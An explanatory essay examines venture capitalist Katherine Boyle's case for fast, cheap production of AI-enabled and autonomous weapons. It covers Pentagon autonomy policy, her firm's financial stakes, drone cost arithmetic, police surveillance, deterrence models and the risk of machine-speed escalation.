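# Katherine Boyle on AI in Defense and Autonomous Systems for National Security

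## Who Boyle is and what the debate is about

Katherine Boyle is an American venture capitalist and a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large Silicon Valley investment firm. She cofounded its American Dynamism practice, which backs companies she describes as supporting the national interest, including weapons makers. Boyle argues that the United States must build AI-enabled and autonomous weapons quickly and cheaply to deter its rivals, and that doing so is morally defensible. Her critics doubt that such weapons deter anyone, object to letting a machine choose whom to kill, and point out that she stands to profit from their sale.

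### Career and board seats

Boyle began as a journalist and spent four years as a reporter at The Washington Post, according to *Katherine Boyle*, a16z's 2021 announcement of her hiring. She then moved into venture capital, first at Founders Fund, according to the show notes for the Acquired podcast interview *American Dynamism (with Katherine Boyle)*, and later at General Catalyst. There she became a partner, co-led the firm's seed investing, which gives young companies their first outside money, and made national security one of her focuses. She was an early investor in Anduril Industries, which makes autonomous weapons and is now the best known of the new defense companies.

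Her current a16z profile, *Katherine Boyle*, lists board seats at Apex Space (satellites), Hadrian Automation (automated factories for precision parts), and Northwood Space (satellite ground stations). She also attends board meetings as a non-voting observer at Saronic Technologies (uncrewed boats) and Castelion (hypersonic missiles). Outside defense, she is a director of FedEx. The profile lists no seat at Anduril.

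### The American Dynamism thesis

Boyle set out her thesis on January 14, 2022, in *Building American Dynamism*. She responds to *The Decadent Society* (2020), in which the columnist Ross Douthat argued that institutions were failing, the economy and technology were stagnant, birth rates were falling and culture was derivative. Boyle agrees about institutions and cites the withdrawal from Afghanistan as evidence. She disagrees about technology, which she considers the one sector that kept growing through innovation for 25 years. Because she thinks government is failing and technology companies are not, she concludes that national renewal has to come from "technologists building companies that support the national interest."

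Boyle gives three reasons for looking to startups rather than a better-run government. She argues that venture capitalists take risks more readily than agencies do and watch results more closely, because their pay depends on those results. She also says that young people who would once have entered public service now join startups. Finally, she thinks the government is changing as a customer, as officials who use modern software at home grow impatient with 20-year-old software at work.

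The weakest step is a comparison she offers for the first of these. Over two decades, she writes, roughly $1 trillion went to American venture-backed companies and $6 trillion to the War on Terror and nation-building in Afghanistan, and the outcomes differed because of incentives. But a venture fund can choose its problems and write off most of its bets, while an army ordered to hold a country can do neither, so the comparison is little evidence of who allocates money better. Her claim that Washington policy does not spur American dynamism also leaves out a good deal of history. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recounts how defense contracts paid for early silicon chips and how the Pentagon's research agency DARPA funded the foundations of the internet. These objections don't show that startups are the wrong builders today, but the history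 suggests that public money had more to do with their success than she allows.

In *Investing in American Dynamism*, Boyle and her fellow general partner David Ulevitch listed defense alongside education, housing and transportation (Ulevitch and Boyle, 2022). The thesis names Anduril and two drone companies, Shield and Skydio, as examples of software remaking the physical world, but contains no argument about autonomous weapons as such. By March 2025, American Dynamism had a dedicated fund of $600 million (Ulevitch and Boyle, 2025, *From Thesis to Meme to Fund*).

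### How Silicon Valley left defense work and came back

In November 2025 Boyle joined Ulevitch and the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, for an episode called *Why Silicon Valley Turned Against Defense (And How We're Fixing It)*. The firm's summary describes decades of alliance between Silicon Valley and defense, then 15 years of hostility in which Google employees revolted over a Pentagon AI contract, and finally a change of heart brought on by Covid and the war in Ukraine.

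The contract was for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze video and images, at first to monitor the Islamic State. Thousands of Google employees protested in 2018, and Google did not renew the contract. Some accounts date the break to 2017, when the Pentagon launched Maven.

The estrangement began before 2018. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists traces it to the 1990s, when the Pentagon warned its suppliers of deep cuts and technology companies turned to consumers. It describes further damage in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how the government had spied through technology companies. Relations were improving by 2015, when Defense Secretary Ash Carter went to Stanford to announce a new Pentagon office for buying from startups. The Maven protest interrupted that improvement and drove out one company, but Palantir, Anduril and Amazon's cloud business carried on with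 the work, and Maven is now a permanent program.

Boyle has given a different reason why companies might leave. In a speech in Washington on November 15, 2023, published as *How to Win the Fight for America*, she recalled warning two years earlier that "Time is Running Out with Silicon Valley." She had worried that if the Pentagon kept buying so slowly, startups with good ideas would give up on defense and look for customers elsewhere. The two reasons call for different remedies, because faster contracts will win back founders who cannot get paid but not engineers who object to the work.

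Then, she told the audience, Russia invaded Ukraine and the prediction became moot: "History had begun again." She presented her firm's bet on America as an investment strategy that took "a little bit of moral courage" to say aloud in San Francisco. She has kept to this account, and a16z's (2026) summary of a February 2026 interview again describes the invasion as having changed everything.

By her own chronology, the return started before the invasion of Ukraine, which seems to have sped it up rather than caused it. She published the thesis about six weeks before the invasion, and she had backed Anduril before she joined a16z. The defense act for 2016 had already let the Pentagon move a successful prototype straight into production under flexible contracts known as other transaction agreements. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and 7,400, worth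 $18 billion, in 2024. Venture investment in defense technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, but that was years after the invasion, and President Trump had meanwhile ordered the Pentagon to buy faster.

The companies have also returned to defense work more fully than their staff have. Google dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons in 2025. Yet after the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over permitted uses of Anthropic's models, nearly 1,000 Google employees and about a hundred from OpenAI signed a letter opposing autonomous killing without human oversight.

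### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out some or all of a task, such as navigating or finding targets, without continuous human direction. Many are unarmed, such as a drone that flies itself home after losing its radio link. Autonomous weapons are a narrower category. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, officially defines them for the United States as weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." (The department has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) No equivalent international definition exists, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and people who argue about autonomous weapons often mean different machines.

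Most of the confusion clears up if one asks what the human does, and when.

| What the human does | Common name | Pentagon category |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses or approves each target | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| Watches, and can veto an attack | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Does nothing after launch | Out of the loop | Autonomous |

The Pentagon counts weapons in the middle row as autonomous too, since they will attack unless the operator intervenes. A veto is less useful when the operator has less time to use it, and someone watching fifty drones has far less time for each than someone watching one.

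The first row is broader than it sounds. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous even though nobody may be able to recall it, because a person picked the target before launch. The person may also pick a specific group of targets. A missile sent against a particular column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, but one sent to find and destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a specific group. The two missiles could differ only in their software or orders, so the Pentagon treats a weapon that has both modes as autonomous.

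### What US policy requires

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon issued the current version in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Breaking Defense reported. The policy also does not require a human to approve each strike. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the original 2012 version. The 2023 text does not use the phrase either.

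The Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Its directive does not define what level is appropriate. A commander who decides where and when to release a weapon, and against what kind of target, may satisfy the rule without seeing the target.

The firmer constraint is a review process in which most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that the weapon will break off or ask for further input if it cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. In the second, they require realistic tests that demonstrate this, along with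 trained operators, a completed legal review and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not work as intended. The standard is an acceptable level of risk, and the directive states that minimizing failure does not mean never engaging a target.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. Neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects such as missiles, or systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets needs the review unless the deputy secretary of defense waives it for urgent military need.

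The clause on updates is the most likely to cause problems for Boyle's companies, because a substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment can trigger both reviews again. This could seriously slow products whose main selling point is software that improves every few weeks. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, accept that testing a model can take longer than building the next one, but argue that cutting the rules would not solve this, because machine-learning systems are hard to test quickly under any rules. They propose putting legal and operational advisers inside the companies so that review runs alongside development.

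These rules may change soon. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell in early September, but on September 23 Wood and Hamilton still described the two-stage review as the rule in force, so the 2023 text remains the best official guide to late 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee has also endorsed writing the "human judgment" requirement into the 2027 defense bill, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. If it passes, a defense secretary could no longer drop the requirement by reissuing a directive.

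### The firm's financial interest

Boyle's venture firm profits if the Pentagon buys what she recommends. The firm owns shares in young companies and makes money when those shares gain value. The value of a company that makes missiles or armed boats depends heavily on government orders, since few other customers may lawfully buy such weapons. Boyle does not hide this. In the 2023 speech, she told her audience, "We're in the business of value creation."

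The orders may soon grow. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) obtained a follow-up memo, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that sets a date of October 1, 2027, for initial operations. The command's approved mission is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities," which is very close to what Boyle has been asking for. Congress must authorize a new combatant command, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

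In June 2026 Hegseth named Marc Andreessen, of Boyle's firm, to the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon's civilian leaders on strategy and the shape of the armed forces. Stanciuc (2026), in *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon's board, and the old line blurs*, counted thirteen names on the list; the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives fifteen members. The board does not award contracts, and Stanciuc calls the appointment legal. But Andreessen's financial disclosure is not public, so outsiders cannot compare his advice with his holdings. Boyle is not on the board, but her firm gains from the decisions the board advises on.

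Elke Schwarz, who studies military AI at Queen Mary University of London, makes a broader criticism, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. She argues that Silicon Valley has taught the Pentagon to prize speed, scale and risk because those qualities make venture investors rich. She may be right about the incentive, but whether speed and scale also win wars is a separate question that battlefield evidence can help settle.

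Boyle's financial interest in these companies is a reason to check her claims, but it does not refute them. She may have invested because she already believed the argument. Her opponents in the procurement fight have interests too. The five largest traditional contractors sell the expensive ships and aircraft she wants to rely on less, and they spend far more on political influence than the new AI companies do. Readers should be most careful about her choice of examples, because an investor has much more reason to mention a drone that worked or a program that ran over budget than a startup whose product failed in the field. Her figures on cost and performance therefore need support from people who do not own shares in these companies.

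## Cheap, mass-produced drones, boats and missiles

Boyle wants the US military to rely less on a few highly capable machines and more on large numbers of cheap ones. She explained the idea most fully in an interview at WSJ Invest Live, a Wall Street Journal event, that a16z released in February 2026. The cheap machines are called attritable systems, which the military can afford to lose in large numbers. The highly capable ones, such as aircraft carriers, are called exquisite systems and are costly and slow to build. Boyle said her firm leaves exquisite systems to the established contractors, who know how to build them but may need ten years for an aircraft. It invests in products that are "10 times as cheap" and that a company can take "from 1 to 10 to 10,000 as quickly as possible."

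### What she wants built

Her model is SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which she credits with training two generations of engineers to make physical things. She says engineers at a traditional contractor build exactly what officials list in their requirements. Musk's engineers design the product and its manufacturing process together, and they remove every part they can do without. Removing a part saves the cost of buying, fitting and repairing it. But a simpler machine usually does less, so the method works only if the buyer will give up some requirements.

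Boyle's main example is Saronic, which makes uncrewed boats. She said the three-year-old company had got its product to service members faster than any other company her firm had seen, and that it designs its boats, which could carry munitions, to be attritable.

She also named Castelion, whose team came from SpaceX and whose missiles fly at five times the speed of sound. A person may pick such a missile's target before launch, so it need not be an autonomous weapon. Boyle's case is therefore as much about price and factory output as about AI.

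She was more surprised by what she heard near Ukraine's border, which she visited with US officials in about mid-2024. She asked people working there which technology mattered most, expecting them to say drones, but they all named Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. This is an anecdote, and the ranking is a little artificial because drone crews need communications too. But it suggests that a drone's price can be misleading, since a cheap drone may be useless without a very expensive network, which in this case belongs to one company.

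Boyle also predicted that "the next war is actually going to be fought in space," and said the country needs attritable systems and offensive weapons there. Her Ukraine story supports her more modest claim that forces on the ground will depend on infrastructure in orbit. She offered little argument for her prediction of a war in space, and she sits on the boards of a satellite maker and a ground-station company, both of which would gain if the Pentagon believed it.

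### How software-defined hardware works

In January 2022 Boyle told the podcast Acquisition Talk that software matters more than any earlier invention because "you can put software on pretty much anything and make it useful." Software-defined hardware is equipment whose abilities depend mainly on code that can be updated after delivery. One example is Mirage, a 52-foot boat that Saronic launched in the summer of 2026. According to the company's announcement, published in Seapower Magazine as *Saronic's Mirage USV Hits the Water* (2026), the boat has a top speed above 35 knots, a range of more than 2,500 nautical miles and a payload of 3,500 pounds.

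A boat of this kind first has to sense what is around it. Cameras and other instruments feed an onboard computer, which sorts the signals into ships, buoys, land and empty water. Saronic's newer cargo boat for the Marines will use passive perception, according to *Saronic to develop autonomous logistics vessel for US Marine Corps* (Bahtic, 2026). Passive sensors receive light or other signals without emitting any, whereas radar emits pulses that an enemy can detect.

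The navigation software then compares the boat's position with its assigned route and sets a heading and speed, changing both to avoid obstacles. If an enemy jams satellite positioning, the software has to estimate the position from other evidence, such as the boat's recent speed and direction.

The boat's task on arrival depends on its payload, which on an armed boat might be a missile. The cargo boat has a modular open architecture, so engineers can attach new equipment through standard connections without redesigning the vessel.

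A person gives the Mirage orders through a command program called Echelon, and it can then operate on its own or under remote supervision. These surveillance missions do not make it a weapon. If it carried a missile and its software chose the target, it would become an autonomous weapon and need the Pentagon's two-stage review.

Engineers study recordings from past voyages, correct the code, test it and send the new version to the whole fleet. The hulls stay the same, so each improvement costs little per boat.

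Software also spreads mistakes. During an Army exercise in Louisiana in 2025, a drone from Skydio, an American manufacturer in which a16z has invested, fell short of its advertised range. Company staff working alongside the soldiers found within 24 hours that the default setting was low power, NBC Miami reported, and fixed the problem by changing it. The easy fix shows an advantage of software-defined hardware. But any other drone with the same default would have had the same fault, and in a war the manufacturer's staff may not be nearby to help.

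### What a cheap drone costs per kill

The standard argument from price comes from Boyle's firm, a16z, but not from Boyle herself. In *The Future of Drone Warfare*, Tseng, Bry and Cronin (2025) discuss $1,000 drones that destroy $10 million tanks. All three have a stake in the comparison, since Ryan Tseng and Adam Bry run the drone companies Shield AI and Skydio, and Matt Cronin advises a16z on national security.

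If 1 drone in 20 destroyed its tank (an invented rate), the attacker would spend $20,000 on $1,000 drones for each $10 million tank destroyed, and the defender would lose 500 times as much. In general, the cost of a kill is the price of the drone divided by its chance of success. At these prices, the attacker spends less than the defender loses as long as more than 1 drone in 10,000 succeeds.

Jamming cuts the radio link between drone and pilot, which lowers the chance of success. If the success rate falls to 1 in 200, a kill costs $200,000 and the ratio is still 50 to 1. The number of drones then matters more than their price. *Drones For Them But Not For Us?* (Stanley, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants 30,000 small attack drones as the first phase of a larger purchase. They would destroy 1,500 tanks at a success rate of 1 in 20, but only 150 at 1 in 200. This supports Boyle's argument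 for mass production. Jamming also explains much of the military interest in autonomy, because a drone that can find its own target does not need the radio link.

The sum also leaves out the operators. Two hundred attempts with hand-flown drones require two hundred flights by trained pilots, who have to be close enough for the enemy to attack them.

The drones' short range is a bigger problem for the 500-to-1 figure. A $1,000 drone can fly far enough when two armies face each other across a front line, but something has to carry it over an ocean. Suppose a $5 million boat carries 20 drones, which together destroy one tank, and the enemy sinks the boat each time. Destroying a tank then costs just over $5 million, and the ratio drops to about 2 to 1. The boat's price is invented too, but any realistic price would make the boat the main expense.

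A defender who fires an expensive missile at a $1,000 drone spends more than the attacker even when the missile hits, and the United States has many expensive targets to defend. Cheap interceptors, such as small drones built to ram other drones, would reduce that loss, but US rivals can build them too. Cheap weapons that can destroy a tank also do not replace it, because the tank's job may be to hold a town.

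### Results in 2025 and 2026

Boyle's own examples are much larger than a $1,000 drone, and the evidence for them is mostly trials and orders. The Navy gave Saronic a production contract worth more than $400 million for the Corsair, its 24-foot boat, according to MarineLink's *U.S. Navy Selects Saronic for Sea Testing of MUSV Marketplace Program* (2026). It also chose Saronic's 180-foot Marauder, which can carry 150 metric tons, for testing at sea along with entries from six other companies. Schuler (2026) reported in *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel* that the Marauder went through more than 140 scenarios before Saronic won a production contract for it in September. The same day, the Navy announced plans to order 30 drone ships, ten from each of three companies. Trevithick (2026), in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships*, called this an important step in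 an area where the Navy "has persistently struggled."

The Marauder is somewhere between 1 and 10 on Boyle's scale of 1 to 10 to 10,000. It is also attritable only in a loose sense. No sailors die when an uncrewed ship is lost, but a navy with ten of them cannot lose many before it runs short.

According to Bahtic, Saronic says it has tested its autonomy technology over 350,000 nautical miles and 55,000 hours. That averages little more than 6 knots, so the total includes a lot of slow running or waiting. The testing is decent evidence that the boats can navigate for long periods, but much weaker evidence that they can do so at high speed while someone is jamming them or shooting at them.

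Castelion's progress has been just as fast but is harder to judge. *Castelion raises $1bn to scale Blackbeard missile and advanced weapons* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the company raised $1 billion in August 2026 to expand production of its Blackbeard missile. The Navy ordered a first batch in September. *US Navy awards defense startup $200 million for Blackbeard hypersonic missile* (Barrett, 2026) values the order at $200 million, but the company's own release, *Castelion Moves Blackbeard into Production with U.S. Navy Order* (Seapower Magazine, 2026), gives the value as "up to" $200 million.

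That month the air-launched version had reached at least captive-carry tests, in which a fighter flies with the missile attached, according to Aviation Week's *Air-launched Blackbeard Missile Shown In Flight Testing*. In October, *Blackbeard Hypersonic Missile Shown Being Fired From Ground Launcher* (Newdick, 2026) described a launch from the ground. The Navy was therefore buying the missile while testing continued, which saves time if the design works but wastes money if it fails. Judging whether Blackbeard is cheap requires knowing how many missiles a contract buys as well as the contract's value.

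Most of the combat evidence comes from other people's weapons. NBC Miami noted that drone strikes have shown that tanks and aircraft costing millions are vulnerable. Ukraine has also sunk Russian warships with explosive uncrewed boats, but it did so in the Black Sea, within reach of its own coast. Boyle called the ground war unusual, a trench war between neighbors that looks like 1914, although she thinks the technology in the air and in space would carry over to the Pacific.

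The Pentagon is planning for far larger numbers. In 2023 it announced its Replicator program, promising "multiple thousands" of attritable systems. For 2027 it has requested $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, 240 times the previous year's amount and more than the whole Marine Corps budget, according to a16z's article *Keeping the Drone Swarm Alive*. The article calls building an autonomous force straightforward but warns that most programs will fail at keeping the drones working in the field, because the military designed its ports and bases around crewed vehicles. The admission is striking because a16z profits when the Pentagon buys drones, though a venture firm could also invest in maintenance.

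A shortage of American-made parts also limits mass production. Boyle conceded in the 2026 interview that many of the simpler components in American drones come from China or other countries. In May 2025 she made a similar point about drone motors, which American companies hardly make, according to TBPN Digest's *Katherine Boyle on the Army's transformation initiative* (2025). She added that motors might not suit venture capital, which depends on a few companies growing enormously. If she is right, investors like her will not close this gap in supply, one of the most serious threats to mass production, and the government may have to pay to close it instead.

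### Changing how the Pentagon buys

In the 2022 interview, Boyle blamed procurement culture rather than procurement law. She said officials had an incentive to choose Lockheed Martin even when a startup had better technology, and that they spread the remaining money too thinly. She had seen the funding of 2,500 companies announced as an achievement, and doubted that even 50 of them were good. She would rather split $100 million into $20 million production contracts for the best five companies than give a thousand companies $100,000 each.

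She cares so much about production contracts because startups typically raise money every 18 to 24 months. A small research grant can support a company through its first years, but after that investors want to see a customer buying the product in quantity. A startup that has to wait five years for the Pentagon to decide will probably fail first.

The comparison with venture capital is flawed because a fund can concentrate its money knowing that one huge success can pay for all its failures, while a navy that chooses the wrong boat still has to find one that works. Eric Lofgren, the podcast's host, also suggested to Boyle that many startups could not handle a large production contract. She replied that the Pentagon overvalues process and undervalues speed. That may be true, but it does not show that a small company can manage large-scale production.

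The Navy's 2026 boat competition is a better approach than the one Katherine Boyle proposed. Officials picked a few winners, as she had urged, but they tested seven entries at sea first and kept three suppliers. The contracts for the Corsair and Blackbeard are also many times larger than the $20 million she asked for in 2022.

By May 2025 Boyle was also praising the Army Transformation Initiative, a plan to drop outdated equipment and buy new technology faster. She discussed it in an interview that her firm published as Boyle, Hays and Coogan's *Startups & Defense* (2025). According to TBPN Digest's summary of her remarks, the Army wants to reopen programs to competition every year or two instead of committing for decades. Her example was the Humvee, which dates from 1980. The military judged it inadequate against roadside bombs in 2004, but manufacturers were still producing it in 2025.

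The old system has wasted money. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in June 2025, a senator noted that the Army had recently spent $2 billion on a scout helicopter that will never fly. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll promised to cut unnecessary requirements and let leaders take risks, according to Vergun (2025), in *Army plans to eliminate programs not contributing to lethality*. The Association of Defense Communities' *Driscoll Wants Contractors to Be More Efficient to Succeed* (2025) reported that he had already said he would count it a success if one of the large prime contractors went out of business within two years. In a hearing recorded by DVIDS, the military's media service, a lawmaker welcomed the aims of the Army's initiative but complained that the committee had received no details more than a month after the announcement.

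Frequent competition also conflicts with mass production. A company that builds a factory for 10,000 boats needs years of orders to recover the cost, and the investment is riskier if the customer may leave next year. Yearly contests help startups compete for a first contract, but put their later orders at risk once they win. Soldiers would also have to train on several models and keep spare parts for each. Modular designs could help if the Pentagon kept the same hull for years and reopened only the software and payload to competition.

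Boyle has changed her mind about startups working for the prime contractors. In 2022 she said Silicon Valley would not invest in companies that subcontract to Lockheed Martin. In 2026 she described a wave of startups that treat Lockheed Martin and Raytheon as customers and partners. She also predicted in 2025 that competition would force the primes to start buying startups within five to ten years. The Pentagon could then end up with a handful of large suppliers again, though with better technology.

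### Police drones

On police drones, Boyle mainly argues against using Chinese ones. In the 2026 interview she said that local police had often flown drones made by DJI, a company based in Shenzhen, and called this "definitely a national security threat" because the data might return to China. She welcomed executive orders steering public agencies toward American-made drones and said the change would create a huge opportunity for investors. Her firm has a direct stake in this change because it has invested in Skydio. DroneXL's *Skydio's Adam Bry Says DJI Tried To Buy The Company In 2014* (2026) put Skydio's valuation at $4.4 billion and cited court filings that estimated DJI's lost US revenue for 2026 at $1.5 billion.

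The Trump administration imposed a sweeping ban on foreign-made drones in December 2025. Stanley, who writes for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), accepts that data security could matter in some cases but thinks most fears about consumer drones are overblown. DJI had about 80% of the American market, including public safety. Before the ban, he writes, the American version of an $800 DJI drone cost three times as much and performed worse, and police officials told him that losing foreign drones would cripple their programs. This is awkward for Boyle, who wants America to have cheap mass producers like DJI.

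Stanley objects mainly to surveillance, whoever makes the drone. At least 1,500 American police departments have drone programs by one count and at least 6,000 by another. Some send drones to emergency calls every day, and police also fly them over protests. Activists have reported drones flying in their faces, and one protester in Minneapolis woke to find a drone outside her bedroom window. Stanley admits that such reports are hard to confirm, partly because people on the ground can look up only a drone's registration number, not its operator. He wants legal limits on government surveillance, local power to ban flights and a public way to identify government and corporate drones.

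Boyle has said little about this. Her argument is about who else might obtain police footage, and replacing DJI drones with Skydio drones could reduce that risk. The police would still collect the footage, and in the interview she did not discuss what they should be allowed to film.

Her colleagues and the companies have said more. A Skydio presentation (2023) lists principles for police use, including transparency, civil liberties and clear oversight. According to a16z's summary of an episode with Boyle's partner David Ulevitch, Flock Safety, which sells surveillance equipment to police, trusts its customers to handle local data rules. The summary adds that drones help Las Vegas police answer emergency calls more efficiently. That is a real benefit, but both replies largely leave the police to restrain themselves, which won't reassure anyone worried about police abuse.

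Companies can also change their voluntary promises. DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Adam Bry, Skydio's chief executive, backed away from a published commitment not to put weapons on its drones, saying this was "not our place to decide." The digital rights group EFF, which has campaigned against armed police robots since 2021, took his remarks as a sign that drone companies might become more willing to arm their products. Bry's view is his own, and Boyle did not call for armed police drones in the interview.

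The firm's founders have funded American drones as well as argued for them. DroneXL (2025) reported that investors including Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz were giving police departments millions of dollars for the drones while Silicon Valley investors lobbied for a ban on DJI. In San Francisco, another donor, the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, gave the police $9.4 million for their drone program while the city had a large budget deficit. Such gifts can let a police force expand its surveillance without persuading taxpayers to pay for it.

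## Deterrence and the race with China and Russia

Boyle wants cheap weapons in large numbers because she thinks they will keep China and Russia from starting a war. Her argument comes mainly from two public appearances. The first was a conference in October 2024, which Mathews (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz defense tech investor Katherine Boyle says ‘Ukraine changed everything’*, covered for Fortune. The second was The a16z Show's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race* (2026), an interview that Boyle conducted on stage in Washington in early March 2026. Karp runs Palantir, which supplies data-analysis software to the military. Put together, her remarks make an argument with four premises:

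1. America's rivals are arming and can compel their best engineers to help. Boyle said in 2024 that Russia and China were investing in weapons manufacturing and, as dictatorships, had "no problem" putting their brightest people to work on it.
2. Military AI is a zero-sum contest, in which one country's gain is another's loss. She told Karp that people in Washington understood this but Silicon Valley did not.
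3. The talent the country needs is in private companies. If young people building new technology do not work with the Pentagon, she said in 2024, "we are going to lose the battle of the future."
4. Superior weapons prevent war or shorten it. She described the aim as making sure the war of the future doesn't happen, or that it is as quick or as precise as possible if it does.

The last premise matters most, because a rival's weapons are a reason to build more only if building more helps.

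### A simple model of deterrence

As an illustration, suppose a country is considering invading an island. Success is worth V and has probability p, and the country loses C whether or not the attack succeeds. Its average gain from attacking is pV − C, so it attacks if pV is greater than C. If V is 100 and C is 40, it attacks when the chance of success is 50%, because the expected prize of 50 is more than 40. At 30%, the expected prize is only 30, so it doesn't attack. The threshold is C divided by V, or 40%.

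Cheap weapons such as missiles and armed boats can lower p by sinking the invasion fleet, and the heavier losses raise C. If C rose to 60, even a 50% chance of success would not make an invasion worthwhile.

These are the attacker's estimates, though, and a weapon it doesn't know about will not change them. This is a problem for software-defined hardware, because a rival can photograph a boat but cannot see its code. A public demonstration would help, but it would also show the rival what to prepare for.

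The attacker may also expect a loss from not attacking, perhaps because the island is drifting permanently out of its reach. If the attacker's leaders put that loss at 15, they will attack even at 30%, since an expected loss of 10 is better than a certain loss of 15.

A larger problem arises when a rival expects p to fall. Suppose p is 50% today, so a war would bring the rival an average gain of 10. It holds off because its threats are winning concessions that will be worth 15 if they continue for years. The United States then announces a buildup that will cut p to 30% in two years, which would be low enough to deter an attack. The rival's threats will be empty by then and the concessions will stop, so they will be worth perhaps 3 in total. War now is still worth 10, so the rival attacks before the buildup is complete.

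The fast buildup Boyle insists on partly solves this problem, because it leaves the rival less time to act. The problem also disappears if the United States is only keeping up. If China's own weapons would otherwise raise p from 30% to 50%, American weapons that hold it at 30% give China no reason to hurry. The danger arises when the United States pulls ahead or seems about to, and Boyle asked Karp how the country could "win this AI race." The target date for the Pentagon's new drone command is also public, so rivals know roughly how long they have.

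### Why rivals are arming

Most people agree that Russia and China are arming, but they disagree about why. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that China's nuclear buildup is probably in part a reaction to American drones, satellites and other technology. He considers a disarming first strike extremely hard to carry out, but a country that feels vulnerable to one may still respond by building more missiles. American planners then count those missiles and ask for more of their own. One company told Boyle that "Xi Jinping is setting our product strategy," and Chinese weapons designers are presumably responding to Washington in a similar way.

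This does not mean the United States should stop on its own. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an August 2026 essay for Noema magazine, the defense analyst John Arquilla harshly criticizes the Pentagon's faith in AI, but he accepts that rivals would exploit any country's unilateral restraint. An arms race is a reason to seek agreements, and Boyle can consistently want weapons until such agreements exist.

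Her point about compelled engineers is weaker. Dictatorships can order people to work on weapons, but she offered no evidence that this produces better weapons. Russia is the obvious case to check. Arquilla writes that Ukraine's AI-assisted drones have helped hold a much larger Russian army to a slower daily advance than the British managed at the Somme. China has far more industry than Russia, so it may do better.

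### Whether military AI is zero-sum

Karp mostly agreed with Boyle about the zero-sum contest, but he corrected her by saying that AI companies do think in zero-sum terms, though only about each other. He thought the choice among countries was between American, Chinese and Russian dominance, and that American military superiority was good for the whole world.

Some military contests are zero-sum, since two hostile navies cannot both control the same strait. But if both sides double their drone fleets, they may both end up poorer with the balance of power unchanged. An accidental nuclear war would be a disaster for everyone, which is impossible in a zero-sum game.

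The United States and China have already acted on that common interest. During the Biden administration, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Scharre would like Russia to make the same commitment. Arquilla wants every nuclear power to go further by promising never to use the weapons first and building that promise into any AI connected to launch systems. He also hopes for agreement to keep humans in the loop for strategic bombing and perhaps for anti-satellite weapons.

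The usual reply is that rivals will cheat. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a rule about human control depends on software and procedures, and no country will let foreigners examine those closely enough to find its weaknesses. Scharre admits he has no solution. Arquilla thinks checking compliance would be no harder than it is under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That seems optimistic, because chemical weapons at least require factories and stockpiles.

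Scharre has a better answer for some weapons, which is that a country may want to keep a limit even if others break it. The United States does this with biological weapons because they could spread back to its own people. The same reasoning applies to automated nuclear launch, which would endanger the country that built it. It applies much less to a drone that finds tanks on its own, since an army that gave up such drones while others kept them could lose battles. Boyle's zero-sum claim is therefore more convincing for the weapons she invests in than for military AI as a whole.

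### Wars that start by accident

Deterrence works on leaders who weigh the costs of an attack. Scharre worries that machines could escalate a conflict before anyone has time to weigh those costs. He compares this to stock markets, where trading programs have caused "flash crashes," in which prices collapse faster than people can react. Exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading, but war has no equivalent. He fears a "flash war" in which each side's machines respond to the other's within moments.

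Competition could push armies to let machines make decisions even if they would rather keep people in charge. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, has asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made worse decisions but made them faster.

Human judgment is valuable here because people can follow vague orders, such as to defend themselves without starting a war. Scharre's example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov knew the system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radars had detected nothing. He correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight glinting off clouds as launches.

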